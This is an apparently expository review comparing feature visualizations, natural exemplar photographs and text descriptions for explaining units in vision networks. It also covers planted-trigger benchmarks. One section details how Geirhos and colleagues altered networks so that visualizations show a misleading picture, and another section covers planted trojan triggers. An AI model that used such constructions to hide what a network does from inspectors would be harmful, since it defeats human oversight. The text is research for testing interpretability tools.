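Suppose a channel gives the new image the values 5, 1, 9 and 2 at four positions, and the averaged list for the real images is 0, 2, 3, 7. The targets are 3, 0, 7 and 2, and the mean squared difference is $(4+1+4+0)/4 = 2.25$. If the new image repeated a dog's eye twenty times, an eye-detecting channel would have high values in too many places, and the matching would push most of them down. This is how VITAL avoids the repetitive patterns of earlier methods. But sorting ignores position, so this step doesn't ensure that the eyes are in the right place on the face. The researchers blame the matching for lost local detail and unrealistic structure, for instance in a picture of a Persian cat.

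The patches for a hidden unit may share things that have nothing to do with the unit, such as grass behind an animal's ear. VITAL therefore multiplies each earlier activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes this relevance by tracing the unit's activation back through the network and attributing it to earlier activations. If LRP assigns no relevance to the grass, the matching does not push the synthetic image to include it.

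Generating an image for a hidden unit takes two to three minutes. The method begins by finding exemplars, so it always takes at least as long as showing them and is only worth using if its images are clearer.

Görgün and colleagues also measured how strongly synthetic images activated 90 hidden units of a ResNet-50, compared with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. They report an area under a curve, which equals the probability that a synthetic image activates the unit more than one of those photographs does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the 2017 recipe and 0.26 for MACO. The 2017 recipe and MACO are designed to maximize activation, but their images usually activated the units less than the best photographs did. In the first laboratory experiments, on an older network, synthetic images had activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs. Görgün and colleagues ran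 the rival methods themselves, so the settings may partly explain the low scores, but the result is a reason not to assume that an optimized image activates a unit as strongly as possible.

### When photographs are the answer key

The main human study of VITAL had 58 volunteers and three parts:

- **Matching a word.** People saw the name of a class and rated how well each method's image reflected it, from 1 to 5. There were ten classes.
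- **Matching real images.** For each of ten hidden units, people saw patches of photographs that strongly activated the unit and rated how well the VITAL and MACO images reflected them.
- **Describing an image.** People described a synthetic image of a class in a few words, without knowing the class. A language model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

VITAL came first in all three parts. In the first two, Görgün and colleagues report an order of magnitude more high ratings (4 or 5) for it than for the other methods. In the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher.

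The second part is the only one about hidden units, and it can't show that synthetic images are better than exemplars, because the exemplars define a perfect score. If the researchers had included another top-ranked patch as a competitor, it would presumably have scored a 5 nearly every time, and a synthetic image can at most equal that. If a synthetic image showed something true about the unit that the patches don't, it would look less like them and lose points.

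For the unit that responds only to tennis balls but whose top photographs all show a dog with a ball, an image of a ball alone is the better explanation, but an image of a dog with a ball would match the patches more closely. The test also favors VITAL over MACO, because VITAL optimizes its images to resemble such patches in the network's internal representations, while MACO never uses them.

The parts about classes have a similar limit. They measure whether people can recognize what a picture shows, and it would be hard to make a synthetic image of espresso that people recognize more easily than a photograph.

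Görgün and colleagues also ran a version of the occlusion task with 42 people, using four output units and nine hidden units chosen at random from a ResNet-50. This test suits the question better because people had to predict the unit's response. DeepInversion, one of the competing methods, reconstructs typical images of a class from a trained network and does not work for hidden units.

| Images shown | Correct, output units | Correct, hidden units |
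|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages for hidden units fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers across nine units. The reported results also don't include exemplars or a group that saw no explanatory images. The lack of such a group matters because all the scores are so high. If the questions were as easy as those in the MACO researchers' pilot, where people scored 83% without explanatory images, most of the 95% came from the photographs in the question, and VITAL's images added little.

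### DiffExplainer and DEXTER: searching for a prompt

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. Many diffusion models take a text prompt, which they first convert into a list of numbers called an embedding. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, search for a prompt that makes an existing diffusion model produce realistic images that activate the unit.

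Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose own method competes with these two, describe the search as

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\bigl[a(x)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the embedding and $p(\cdot\mid c)$ is the distribution of images that the diffusion model produces from it. The method changes the image only by changing this embedding. In each round, it generates an image from the current embedding, measures the unit's activation, and follows the gradient back through the network and the diffusion model to improve the embedding.

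Searching for prompts suits units that respond to something with a name. Zhou and colleagues argue that it suits hidden units poorly, because there may be no prompt that picks out, say, an edge with a certain curvature and a certain texture beside it. If the best available prompt is "feather", people will see whole feathers even if the unit responds only to a detail of them. Their argument is plausible, and DiffExplainer did poorly in their tests, but they have a competing method and tested DiffExplainer on only one network.

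### EnergyDPS: steering each denoising step

Zhou and colleagues remove the prompt. They ask what collection of images would best show a unit's influence, and answer with two requirements. The images should activate the unit to some chosen level on average, and apart from that they should be as much like natural images as possible. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under a model of natural images, the collection that meets both requirements is

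$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. ("As much like natural images as possible" means that $q$ has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

Suppose that 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4. The formula changes the shares like this:

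| Activation | Natural images | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 2 | 9% | 32% | 14% |
| 4 | 1% | 26% | 84% |

As $\beta$ grows, the collection moves smoothly from ordinary images to the most activating ones.

EnergyDPS draws samples from such a collection with an existing diffusion model and no further training. At each denoising step it:

1. predicts what the finished image will look like,
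2. runs this prediction through the network under study and reads the unit's activation,
3. takes the usual denoising step, and
4. nudges the picture in the direction that would raise the activation, by an amount proportional to $\beta$.

The many steps make it slower and more memory-hungry than methods that optimize a single image.

Zhou and colleagues also argue against exemplars because a rule such as "show the top four" gives full weight to images just above the cutoff and none to those just below, so a small change in the cutoff can change what the unit seems to mean. People do have trouble predicting how a unit responds to less extreme photographs after seeing only the most extreme ones. This can be remedied without synthetic images by drawing real photographs from a large dataset with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta a(x)}$. With a moderate $\beta$, the sample will include weaker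 examples too. (With a very large $\beta$, as Zhou and colleagues point out, only the few top photographs remain.) Such a sample is the natural comparison for EnergyDPS, since it follows the same principle and requires almost no computation.

The pilot study used 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, which a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in the vision network DINOv3. For each feature, the study showed four human raters and two AI models sets of four images from each method, without identifying the method. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a meaning.

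| Images | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |

EnergyDPS led by about one point in the human ratings. The descriptions of its images also varied least, though its lead over DiffExplainer was small (0.2505 against 0.2643). The researchers matched activation across the methods, using each feature's top four photographs to set the level, so lower activation does not explain why the EnergyDPS images looked clearer.

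Those top four photographs appear beside the synthetic images in a figure, but nobody rated them. The raters also weren't asked to predict anything, so the scores show that the synthetic images conveyed a clear idea, but not that the idea was correct. For example, four sharp pictures of birds in flight may suggest "birds" to everybody even if the feature responds to wings.

The four studies gave photographs different roles:

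| Study | People | Measure | Role of photographs that strongly activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, occlusion | 174 | Predicting a response | None |
| VITAL, ratings | 58 | Resemblance and recognition | Standard to match, for hidden units |
| VITAL, occlusion | 42 | Predicting a response | None |
| EnergyDPS, pilot | 4, and 2 AI models | Clarity of shared meaning | Set the activation level |

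EnergyDPS beat MACO, and MACO beat the 2017 recipe, which had lost to exemplars on the task with unaltered photographs. These results don't show whether the newer methods beat exemplars, because the studies used different networks, units and tasks, and none compared the newer methods with exemplars on a common scale. One extra group in the MACO study, shown four exemplars per unit, would have allowed that comparison.

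### Networks built to deceive the optimizer

Better synthetic images may still mislead if the network responds to them for different reasons than it responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered networks to show that these reasons can be completely different.

Their first construction is a small circuit that they attach to a trained network. Say that one existing unit responds to feathers, with activation $F$, and another to donuts, with activation $D$. The researchers train a classifier whose output $z$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during optimization. A new unit then computes

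$$A = \max(0,\ D - kz) + \max(0,\ F + kz - k)$$

where $k$ is a large constant. Take $k=100$, $D=3$ and $F=8$. For a photograph, $z=1$, so the first term is 0 and the second is 8. The unit behaves exactly like the feather detector. For an optimized image, $z=0$, so the first term is 3 and the second is 0, and the unit behaves like the donut detector. Anyone who visualizes the unit will see a donut, though the unit ignores donuts in photographs.

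The trick works because optimization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph, so the classifier can recognize its images at every step. The classifier labeled 99.49% of test images correctly. The researchers attached such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could shuffle the visualizations among the units or replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

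Their second construction, which needs no classifier, gives a unit an extra component that stays inactive until the unit's activation exceeds anything that photographs produce. Optimization pushes the activation past that point and activates the component, which then determines the image. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

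An inspector who didn't train the network therefore can't rely on these synthetic images alone. Exemplars can also be unreliable, because the added component can change which photographs rank highest if it switches on at a lower level, such as the 95th percentile of activations on photographs. Neither construction shows that ordinarily trained networks contain anything similar.

### Do ordinary networks process both kinds of image alike?

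Geirhos and colleagues designed the layer-by-layer comparison in InceptionV1, described earlier, to find out whether the two also come apart in an unaltered network. They computed three average rank correlations in each layer: between photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), between photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and between photographs and synthetic images of the same class ($\rho_{\text{syn}}$). They then rescaled the last one:

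$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the network treats a synthetic cat like a photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means that it treats the synthetic cat like a photograph of an airplane. The score rose clearly above 0 only in the last third of the layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

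That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Photographs of one class tend to share backgrounds as well as objects, so a synthetic image that isolated the cause of a response would score lower on the check because it left the backgrounds out. But an image that isolated a cat should still activate the middle-layer detectors for ears and fur more than a photograph of an airplane does, so a score near 0 is still evidence against the 2017 recipe.

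The researchers recommend the check for every new method but warn that passing it doesn't prove a method reliable. Natural exemplars pass by definition, since they are photographs. VITAL would probably do well too, because it optimizes its images to produce activations similar to those of photographs in the layers the check examines. A high score for VITAL would therefore mostly confirm that the optimization had worked.

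### What the theorems rule out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when knowing a unit's extremes is enough to predict its behavior. They treat the unit as a function $a(x)$ from images to numbers between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. A person or procedure then uses the two images and their values to predict $a(x)$ for new images.

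One crude strategy always works to some extent. Guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation every time, and no guess will be off by more than half the range. The main theorem says that for many kinds of function, no strategy can guarantee anything better. For every unit $a$ of such a kind and every prediction rule, there is another unit $a'$ of the same kind with exactly the same visualization, for which some prediction $\hat a(x)$ is off by at least half the range:

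$$\max_x |a'(x) - \hat a(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{a'_{\max} - a'_{\min}}{2}$$

A unit that responds to a single brightness value between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose its activation is 0 at brightness 0 and 1 at brightness 1. It might stay at 0 until brightness 0.99 and then rise to 1, or it might reach 1 by brightness 0.01 and stay there. The visualization is the same in both cases, but at brightness 0.5 the activation is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so any guess is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

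Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little:

| What one knows about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upward everywhere) | No | No |
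| It can't be steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

The inputs that maximize and minimize a unit's output may not show how it responds to other inputs, even if the unit is linear and has only two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. An explanation should show which input matters more, and the extremes don't.

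These results show that no improvement in the optimizer, or in how people interpret its images, can guarantee that the images that maximize and minimize an arbitrary unit's activation are enough to explain it. People who rely on these images also need other evidence or some knowledge of the network.

The theorems do not show that visualizations are uninformative in practice. They prove that a deceptive twin $a'$ exists, not that training is likely to produce it. The assumption about training is also weaker than it sounds, because it allows any training data, not only ImageNet, and even data chosen to produce the twin. The error is the maximum over all possible inputs, most of which look like static. The proofs are therefore consistent with the finding that people who saw synthetic images predicted responses to photographs better than chance.

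The theorems don't favor exemplars either. Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument extends to the most activating images in a dataset, since two simple functions can have the same five or ten peaks and still differ greatly close to them. If exemplars work better, the reason must lie in the properties of real networks and photographs, and only experiments can establish it. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with dataset examples and other methods.

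### The closer to photographs, the less there is to discover

Newer methods produce clearer synthetic images by making them more like natural images. Each method therefore loses some of the intended advantage of optimization, which was to show what a unit responds to beyond what the images in a dataset can reveal.

MACO gives up some activation to make its images more realistic. When the researchers removed its transparency mask, cropping and noise, the average activation of output units in a vision transformer rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like real images of the class (their measured distance rose from 572 to 707). The researchers acknowledge that showing what a network has learned, including misleading cues, may require images that depart from the spectrum of photographs. But MACO constrains only the spectrum, so if a dog appears in a MACO image, the optimizer put it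 there to raise the activation. The original argument for synthetic images therefore still largely holds.

VITAL depends on its real images much more directly. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, a separate model (CLIP) recognized the intended class in 47% of VITAL's pictures, down from 67%. The network under study still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class. What a person sees therefore depends heavily on the chosen photographs, even when the network's classification doesn't change. For a hidden unit, VITAL relies on LRP relevance scores to separate the tennis ball from the dog, so it will draw the dog if LRP wrongly marks the dog as relevant.

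Images that leave out parts of an object can be harder to understand. For the mushroom class agaric, the version with relevance scores showed only the cap and the color of the spore print, without the stem. That may be closer to what the network uses, but Görgün and colleagues concede that people need the whole object to understand it, and by default they don't use relevance scores for output units.

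EnergyDPS carries over coincidences from natural images as a direct consequence of its formula. For any two images,

$$\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\; e^{\beta\,(a(x_1)-a(x_2))}$$

If both activate the unit equally, the last factor is 1 and their relative frequency is the same as in nature. Suppose the unit responds only to tennis balls, and 99% of natural images with a ball also show a dog. An ideal EnergyDPS sample will then show a dog 99% of the time, and all four images in a set will show a dog with a ball about 96% of the time, so the viewer is no better off than with exemplars.

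The method can separate the ball from the dog only if the dog changes the activation. If balls without dogs activate the unit more strongly by 1, then $\beta = 5$ multiplies their frequency relative to balls with dogs by about 148, and most samples will show a ball alone. But a $\beta$ that large also pushes the samples far from natural images in every other respect that affects the unit, and the samples were meant to stay close to natural images so that they would be clear. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

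A diffusion model trained on a huge collection of images can show combinations that are missing from ImageNet, but these methods are still limited to what is reasonably common in their training images. A natural-looking synthetic image adds little when the top photographs already reveal what a unit responds to. It could be worth generating when they don't, and the cleanest way to find out is to test it on units in which the experimenter has planted a known trigger.

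## Cases where natural exemplars mislead, and tests with planted features

Nine photographs can mislead a viewer about a unit even if they all activate it strongly. One cause is that the collection they come from has no picture of what the unit responds to most. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic units, notes that the dataset determines which concepts a search can find. A narrow collection can also make a unit look meaningless. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes neurons in the monkey visual system, reports that some seemingly uninterpretable neurons showed clear preferences when researchers tested more varied images.

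Natural exemplars can also mislead when two things always appear together, like the dog and the tennis ball. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a neuron whose top-ranked photographs show planes, which may recognize planes in general or only planes in the sky. *Deephys* (2023) has a cleaner example, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own color. The top images for two neurons show pink fives, so the neurons could be responding to the color, the shape or both. A second set of images shuffles the colors among the digits, so that pink appears without the five. Editing can separate such features in photographs. In an experiment described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised a neuron's response.

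The top images can also miss a second meaning. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) looked at the 100 images that most activated one neuron and found apples, sports and three images dominated by a net-like pattern. If a viewer sees nine of those images, chosen at random, the chance that none of them shows the net is

$$\frac{91 \times 90 \times 89}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 75\%$$

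Showing more images helps, but some of what a neuron responds to may appear only much further down the ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) compared short descriptions of some of the most interpretable neurons in two networks with images drawn from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's ranking. The descriptions fit the top 0.1% well, but the other images began to show quite different things. This may be partly because the dataset runs out of suitable pictures. The top 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set, for example, is 50 photographs, and the set has only 50 of each class.

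### A unit with a hidden trigger

Suppose a unit responds to stripes and, much more strongly, to a purple hexagon:

$$a(x) = 5\,s(x) + 20\,t(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the share of the image that stripes cover, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the image contains the hexagon and 0 if it doesn't. No photograph in the dataset contains the hexagon, so the nine exemplars are the nine most striped photographs, and a viewer concludes that the unit detects stripes. This viewer will answer every question about photographs from the dataset correctly but has missed the strongest cause of the unit's response.

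| Query images | Activations | The viewer picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, or plain wall | 4 and 0 | The zebra | Right |
| Plain wall, or plain wall with hexagon | 0 and 20 | Either one | Right half the time |
| Zebra, or plain wall with hexagon | 4 and 20 | The zebra | Wrong |

To notice the problem, a test must measure accuracy on questions where the trigger decides the answer, and report it separately. Write $A_t$ for this accuracy, $A_s$ for accuracy on the other questions, and $q$ for the share of questions that involve the trigger. Overall accuracy is

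$$A = (1-q)\,A_s + q\,A_t$$

If one question in a hundred asks the viewer to choose between a hexagon and stripes, the viewer still scores 99% overall, and a perfect explanation would raise that score by only one point. On those questions alone, it would raise the score by 100 points. Pairs like the last one in the table are the most useful, because someone who knows only about stripes does worse on them than someone who guesses.

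A larger dataset doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 contains the hexagon. A collection of 50,000 photographs has about a 61% chance of containing no hexagons. A collection of 1.28 million will have about 13 photographs with one. Each of these activates the unit more than any striped photograph can, so they will probably take all nine places. The viewer then learns about hexagons but not stripes, and has to guess on nearly every ordinary photograph.

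An optimizer isn't limited to the dataset, so it could produce a striped image with a hexagon in it, provided that a faint or partial hexagon already raises the activation a little. This is the situation in which synthetic images have the best claim to beat exemplars. (The altered networks that Geirhos and colleagues built show the reverse, with synthetic images that mislead about how a unit responds to photographs.)

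### One neuron, three interpretations

The best evidence that exemplars from different collections can suggest different meanings for the same unit comes from a study of a text model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron.

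Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were descriptions of events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have become confident in an incomplete idea of the neuron.

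To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
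| Chance | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The sample is small, but the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, had a pattern as often as those for real neurons. An obvious common theme among a unit's exemplars is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the unit to represent that theme.

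The researchers trace the effect partly to the datasets. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's representation of it, so each dataset occupies its own region of the representation space. Within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbors and share a topic. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since they differed widely in how many they reported.

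Some meanings did carry over across datasets. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets and suggest looking for the same illusion in images.

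The closest counterpart for images is a study by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used an automatic method, NetDissect, to label neurons in a network that recognizes scenes. NetDissect needs photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. It gives a neuron the name of the object whose outlines best overlap the places where the neuron is most active. The researchers ran it once with a collection called ADE20k and once with another called Pascal:

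| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (overlap) | Label from Pascal (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 384 | Washer (0.043) | Bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |

Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both, about half received very different ones (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). Polysemantic neurons explain little of this, since only 7 of the 69 overlapped both of their objects by more than 0.04, the method's usual threshold. The count may be too low, because it excludes runway and airplane as similar labels, though they are neighboring objects that a viewer might confuse.

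This is weaker evidence against exemplars than the study of BERT. NetDissect can only use names that the collection provides, so some labels may differ only because one collection has no name for the object. Many of the overlaps are also tiny, so those labels described their neurons poorly to begin with. No one showed people the top photographs from each collection, either. A direct test would show two groups of people exemplars from different collections and ask both groups about query images from each collection. If people did well only when the exemplars and query images came from the same collection, the illusion would extend to vision.

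### Asking people to find a planted trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared interpretability tools on a ResNet-50 in which they had planted 12 trojans, features that make the network give a wrong label. Because they had chosen these features, they knew what a good tool should reveal.

| Type of trigger (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
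|---|---|---|
| A patch added to the image | Smiley emoji, labeled "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin, labeled "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | Fork, labeled "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The first test covered 16 tools that make saliency maps. It was generous, because the tools received images that already contained a patch and only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to beat a plain edge detector. Only one, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

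The main comparison tested nine tools that create images without being given an example of the trigger. Each tool produced ten images per trigger. Participants viewed these images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine together, for 1,000 participants in total.

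No single tool helped people find the trigger more than half the time. The combination of all nine did best, though its lead was not statistically significant. None of the tools was generally successful on the style triggers. Feature visualizations that adjust spatial frequencies, as the 2017 recipe does, were among the worst tools, but a version that encodes the image differently was among the best. Images for the network's output unit ("cicada") worked better than images for ten inner units that contributed to it. The researchers suspect that a trigger usually acts through many inner units, each of which also responds to distracting things.

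### Would exemplars have found the triggers?

Casper and colleagues argue that a tool that relies on a dataset can find a trigger only if the dataset contains it. This follows from how such tools work, and it applies to exemplars too. But the study didn't show exemplars to any group, so it didn't measure how much worse exemplars would have done than the nine tools.

Exemplars from unaltered photographs would presumably have been useless for the patches and styles, but they might have helped with the natural objects. Although fork is not an ImageNet class, some ImageNet photographs have forks in them, and the altered network labels some of these as cicadas, so a search through the dataset could find them. However, the validation set also has 50 photographs of real cicadas, which could easily take all nine places. The top nine images would then not show the second meaning, fork. A researcher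 could improve the baseline considerably by leaving out the cicadas and showing the nine highest-ranked photographs of anything else.

Synthetic images can have the same problem. One team in a later competition on this benchmark found that images made to maximize an output unit's activation tended to show the ordinary features of the class and obscure the trigger.

SNAFUE, one of the more successful tools, pasted small natural pictures into photographs and kept the ones that most increased the network's confidence in the target label. This shows that natural images can reveal a trigger when they are combined in ways not found in the dataset. But SNAFUE also relied on synthetic patches, because it chose candidate pictures that resembled them.

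Entrants to the competition had to beat the best earlier score, 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun and colleagues' entry set a new record with a modified version of one of the earlier tools. The style triggers remained hard to find.

Entrants could also look for four secret triggers, which turned out to be a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This was a harder task in one respect, since there were no options to choose from:

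| Entry | Output | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Synthetic patches | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Synthetic images with captions | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Synthetic images | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Natural patches | 1 |

The results are encouraging for synthetic images, but they show what a skilled team can do with a tool, and an ordinary viewer might not do as well. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents its success as a sign of its potential for interactive debugging, in which the user keeps trying new ideas. The entry by Yun and colleagues and the automated version of TextCAVs also compared the altered network with an unaltered one, a comparison that isn't available to someone explaining a unit in an ordinary network.

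### Functions with known answers

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built over 2,000 small functions with known behavior and asked language models to describe them. The inputs are words, strings and numbers, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about images. It is still useful because, unlike the study of planted triggers, it compared exemplars with an alternative.

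Two groups of functions resemble the cases in this section. *Entity* functions return a high value for words associated with a concept, such as road transport, and 60 of them respond to either of two concepts. *Relation* functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and some have an exception, such as returning nothing for countries in Asia.

The language model worked under three conditions. It saw a fixed set of exemplars, or it chose its own inputs and observed the outputs, or it started from the exemplars and then ran experiments. A second model scored each description by using it to pick the correct example from three, so guessing would give about 0.33. The scores for GPT-4, the best model tested, were:

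| What GPT-4 had | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Its own experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

For entities, experiments were a poor substitute for exemplars and added nothing when combined with them. GPT-4 tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. For relations, adding experiments to exemplars raised the score by 18 points. Exemplars seem to be good at showing which inputs to examine, and experiments may then help people or models work out the rule.

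These exemplars had an advantage over real ones because they always included two inputs from a human-written list of suitable inputs for each function, alongside eight unrelated ones. The benchmark therefore excludes cases in which the dataset lacks what the unit responds to.

For functions with exceptions, Schwettmann and colleagues drew two of the ten test questions from the exceptional region, however small it was. A description that missed the exception could still score about 0.8, so it would be better to report those two questions separately. In 2023, even the best model that experimented on the functions failed to describe 48% of them adequately, though current models would probably do better.

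*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) applies the idea to vision with synthetic neurons. Each one uses a detector that can look for anything a user names, so the researchers can specify in words what the neuron responds to. Their system runs its own experiments on images and then describes the neuron. Its descriptions predicted neurons' behavior better than those from baseline methods, and in many cases as well as human labels. These synthetic neurons would suit a test of exemplars, because an experimenter can choose a concept that the dataset lacks or two concepts that always appear together in it.

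### Are planted features a fair test?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a planted trigger may be much easier to find than a real fault that a network learned on its own, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. They also caution that failure on 12 multiple-choice questions may not be strong evidence against a tool. In the competition report, they describe the benchmark more modestly as a basic sanity check.

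A trigger can be hard to find even when its link to a label is strong. The style triggers worked at least 82% of the time, yet no tool revealed them. But a tool that finds a planted fork may well miss a fainter association that the network picked up from its training data. The natural objects are the most realistic of the planted triggers, because networks learn to associate forks with food in much the same way. All of these triggers also act on the network's final labels, so a tool that reveals them might not help explain a channel in the middle of the network.

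A researcher can check a prediction about any unit by measuring its activation, so the usual claim that only planted features have a known right answer is slightly too strong. With a planted feature, the researcher also knows which images to try. If nobody suspects that a hexagon matters, nobody will put one in a query image, and the exemplars will still score perfectly.

The known answer also includes only what the experimenter planted. The "cicada" unit learned many other things from its training data, and a tool that correctly reveals one of them gets no credit.

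A more serious problem for a comparison with exemplars is that the choice of features can decide the winner. An experimenter who plants only triggers that are absent from the dataset has guaranteed that exemplars will fail. A fair benchmark would include several kinds of unit, among them some that exemplars ought to explain well, and would test each with query images that expose the likely mistake:

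| What the unit responds to | Query images that expose the mistake |
|---|---|
| Stripes, and a hexagon that the dataset lacks | Zebra without a hexagon, plain wall with one |
| A ball that always appears with a dog | Ball without a dog, dog without a ball |
| Cat faces, and more weakly fronts of cars | Front of a car, unrelated object |
| Stripes only | Striped object, plain object |

The results should stay separate for each kind of unit, because an average would depend on how many of each kind the experimenter chose to include. A new method that outperforms natural examples on the first three kinds and matches them on the last would help anyone who suspects a hidden trigger. How much it would help with ordinary networks depends on how common the first three kinds are in them, which a benchmark of planted features can't measure.

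## Text descriptions as a rival to exemplars

One of the two entries that found all four secret triggers in the 2024 competition returned words instead of pictures. Viewers shown nine exemplars have to work out what the photographs have in common. They don't have to do this with a description such as "spoon", though the description may be wrong. Researchers have built many systems that write such descriptions automatically, and have mostly compared them with one another.

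### From activations to a word

*CLIP-Dissect* has one of the simplest pipelines. It needs a network to explain, a collection of unlabeled photographs and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English.

1. CLIP, the network that relates images to text, scores how well each word fits each photograph.
2. The network under study processes the same photographs, and the method records the unit's average activation for each.
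3. The method compares the two sets of numbers and gives the unit the word whose scores best match its activations.

Much depends on how the third step measures the match. Plain cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to photographs that barely activate the unit. The default measure gives each photograph $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the chance that it belongs among the unit's highly activating photographs. The score of a word $t$ is then

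$$\log \prod_i \bigl[1 + w_i\,(p(t\mid x_i) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $p(t\mid x_i)$ is how well the word fits the photograph. The last term gives less credit to words that fit nearly everything, such as "object", and $\lambda$ sets how much less.

With invented numbers, the product in the first term works out as follows for two words:

| Photograph | Weight | Fit of "stripes" | Factor | Fit of "zebra" | Factor |
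|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Striped shirt | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Brown horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
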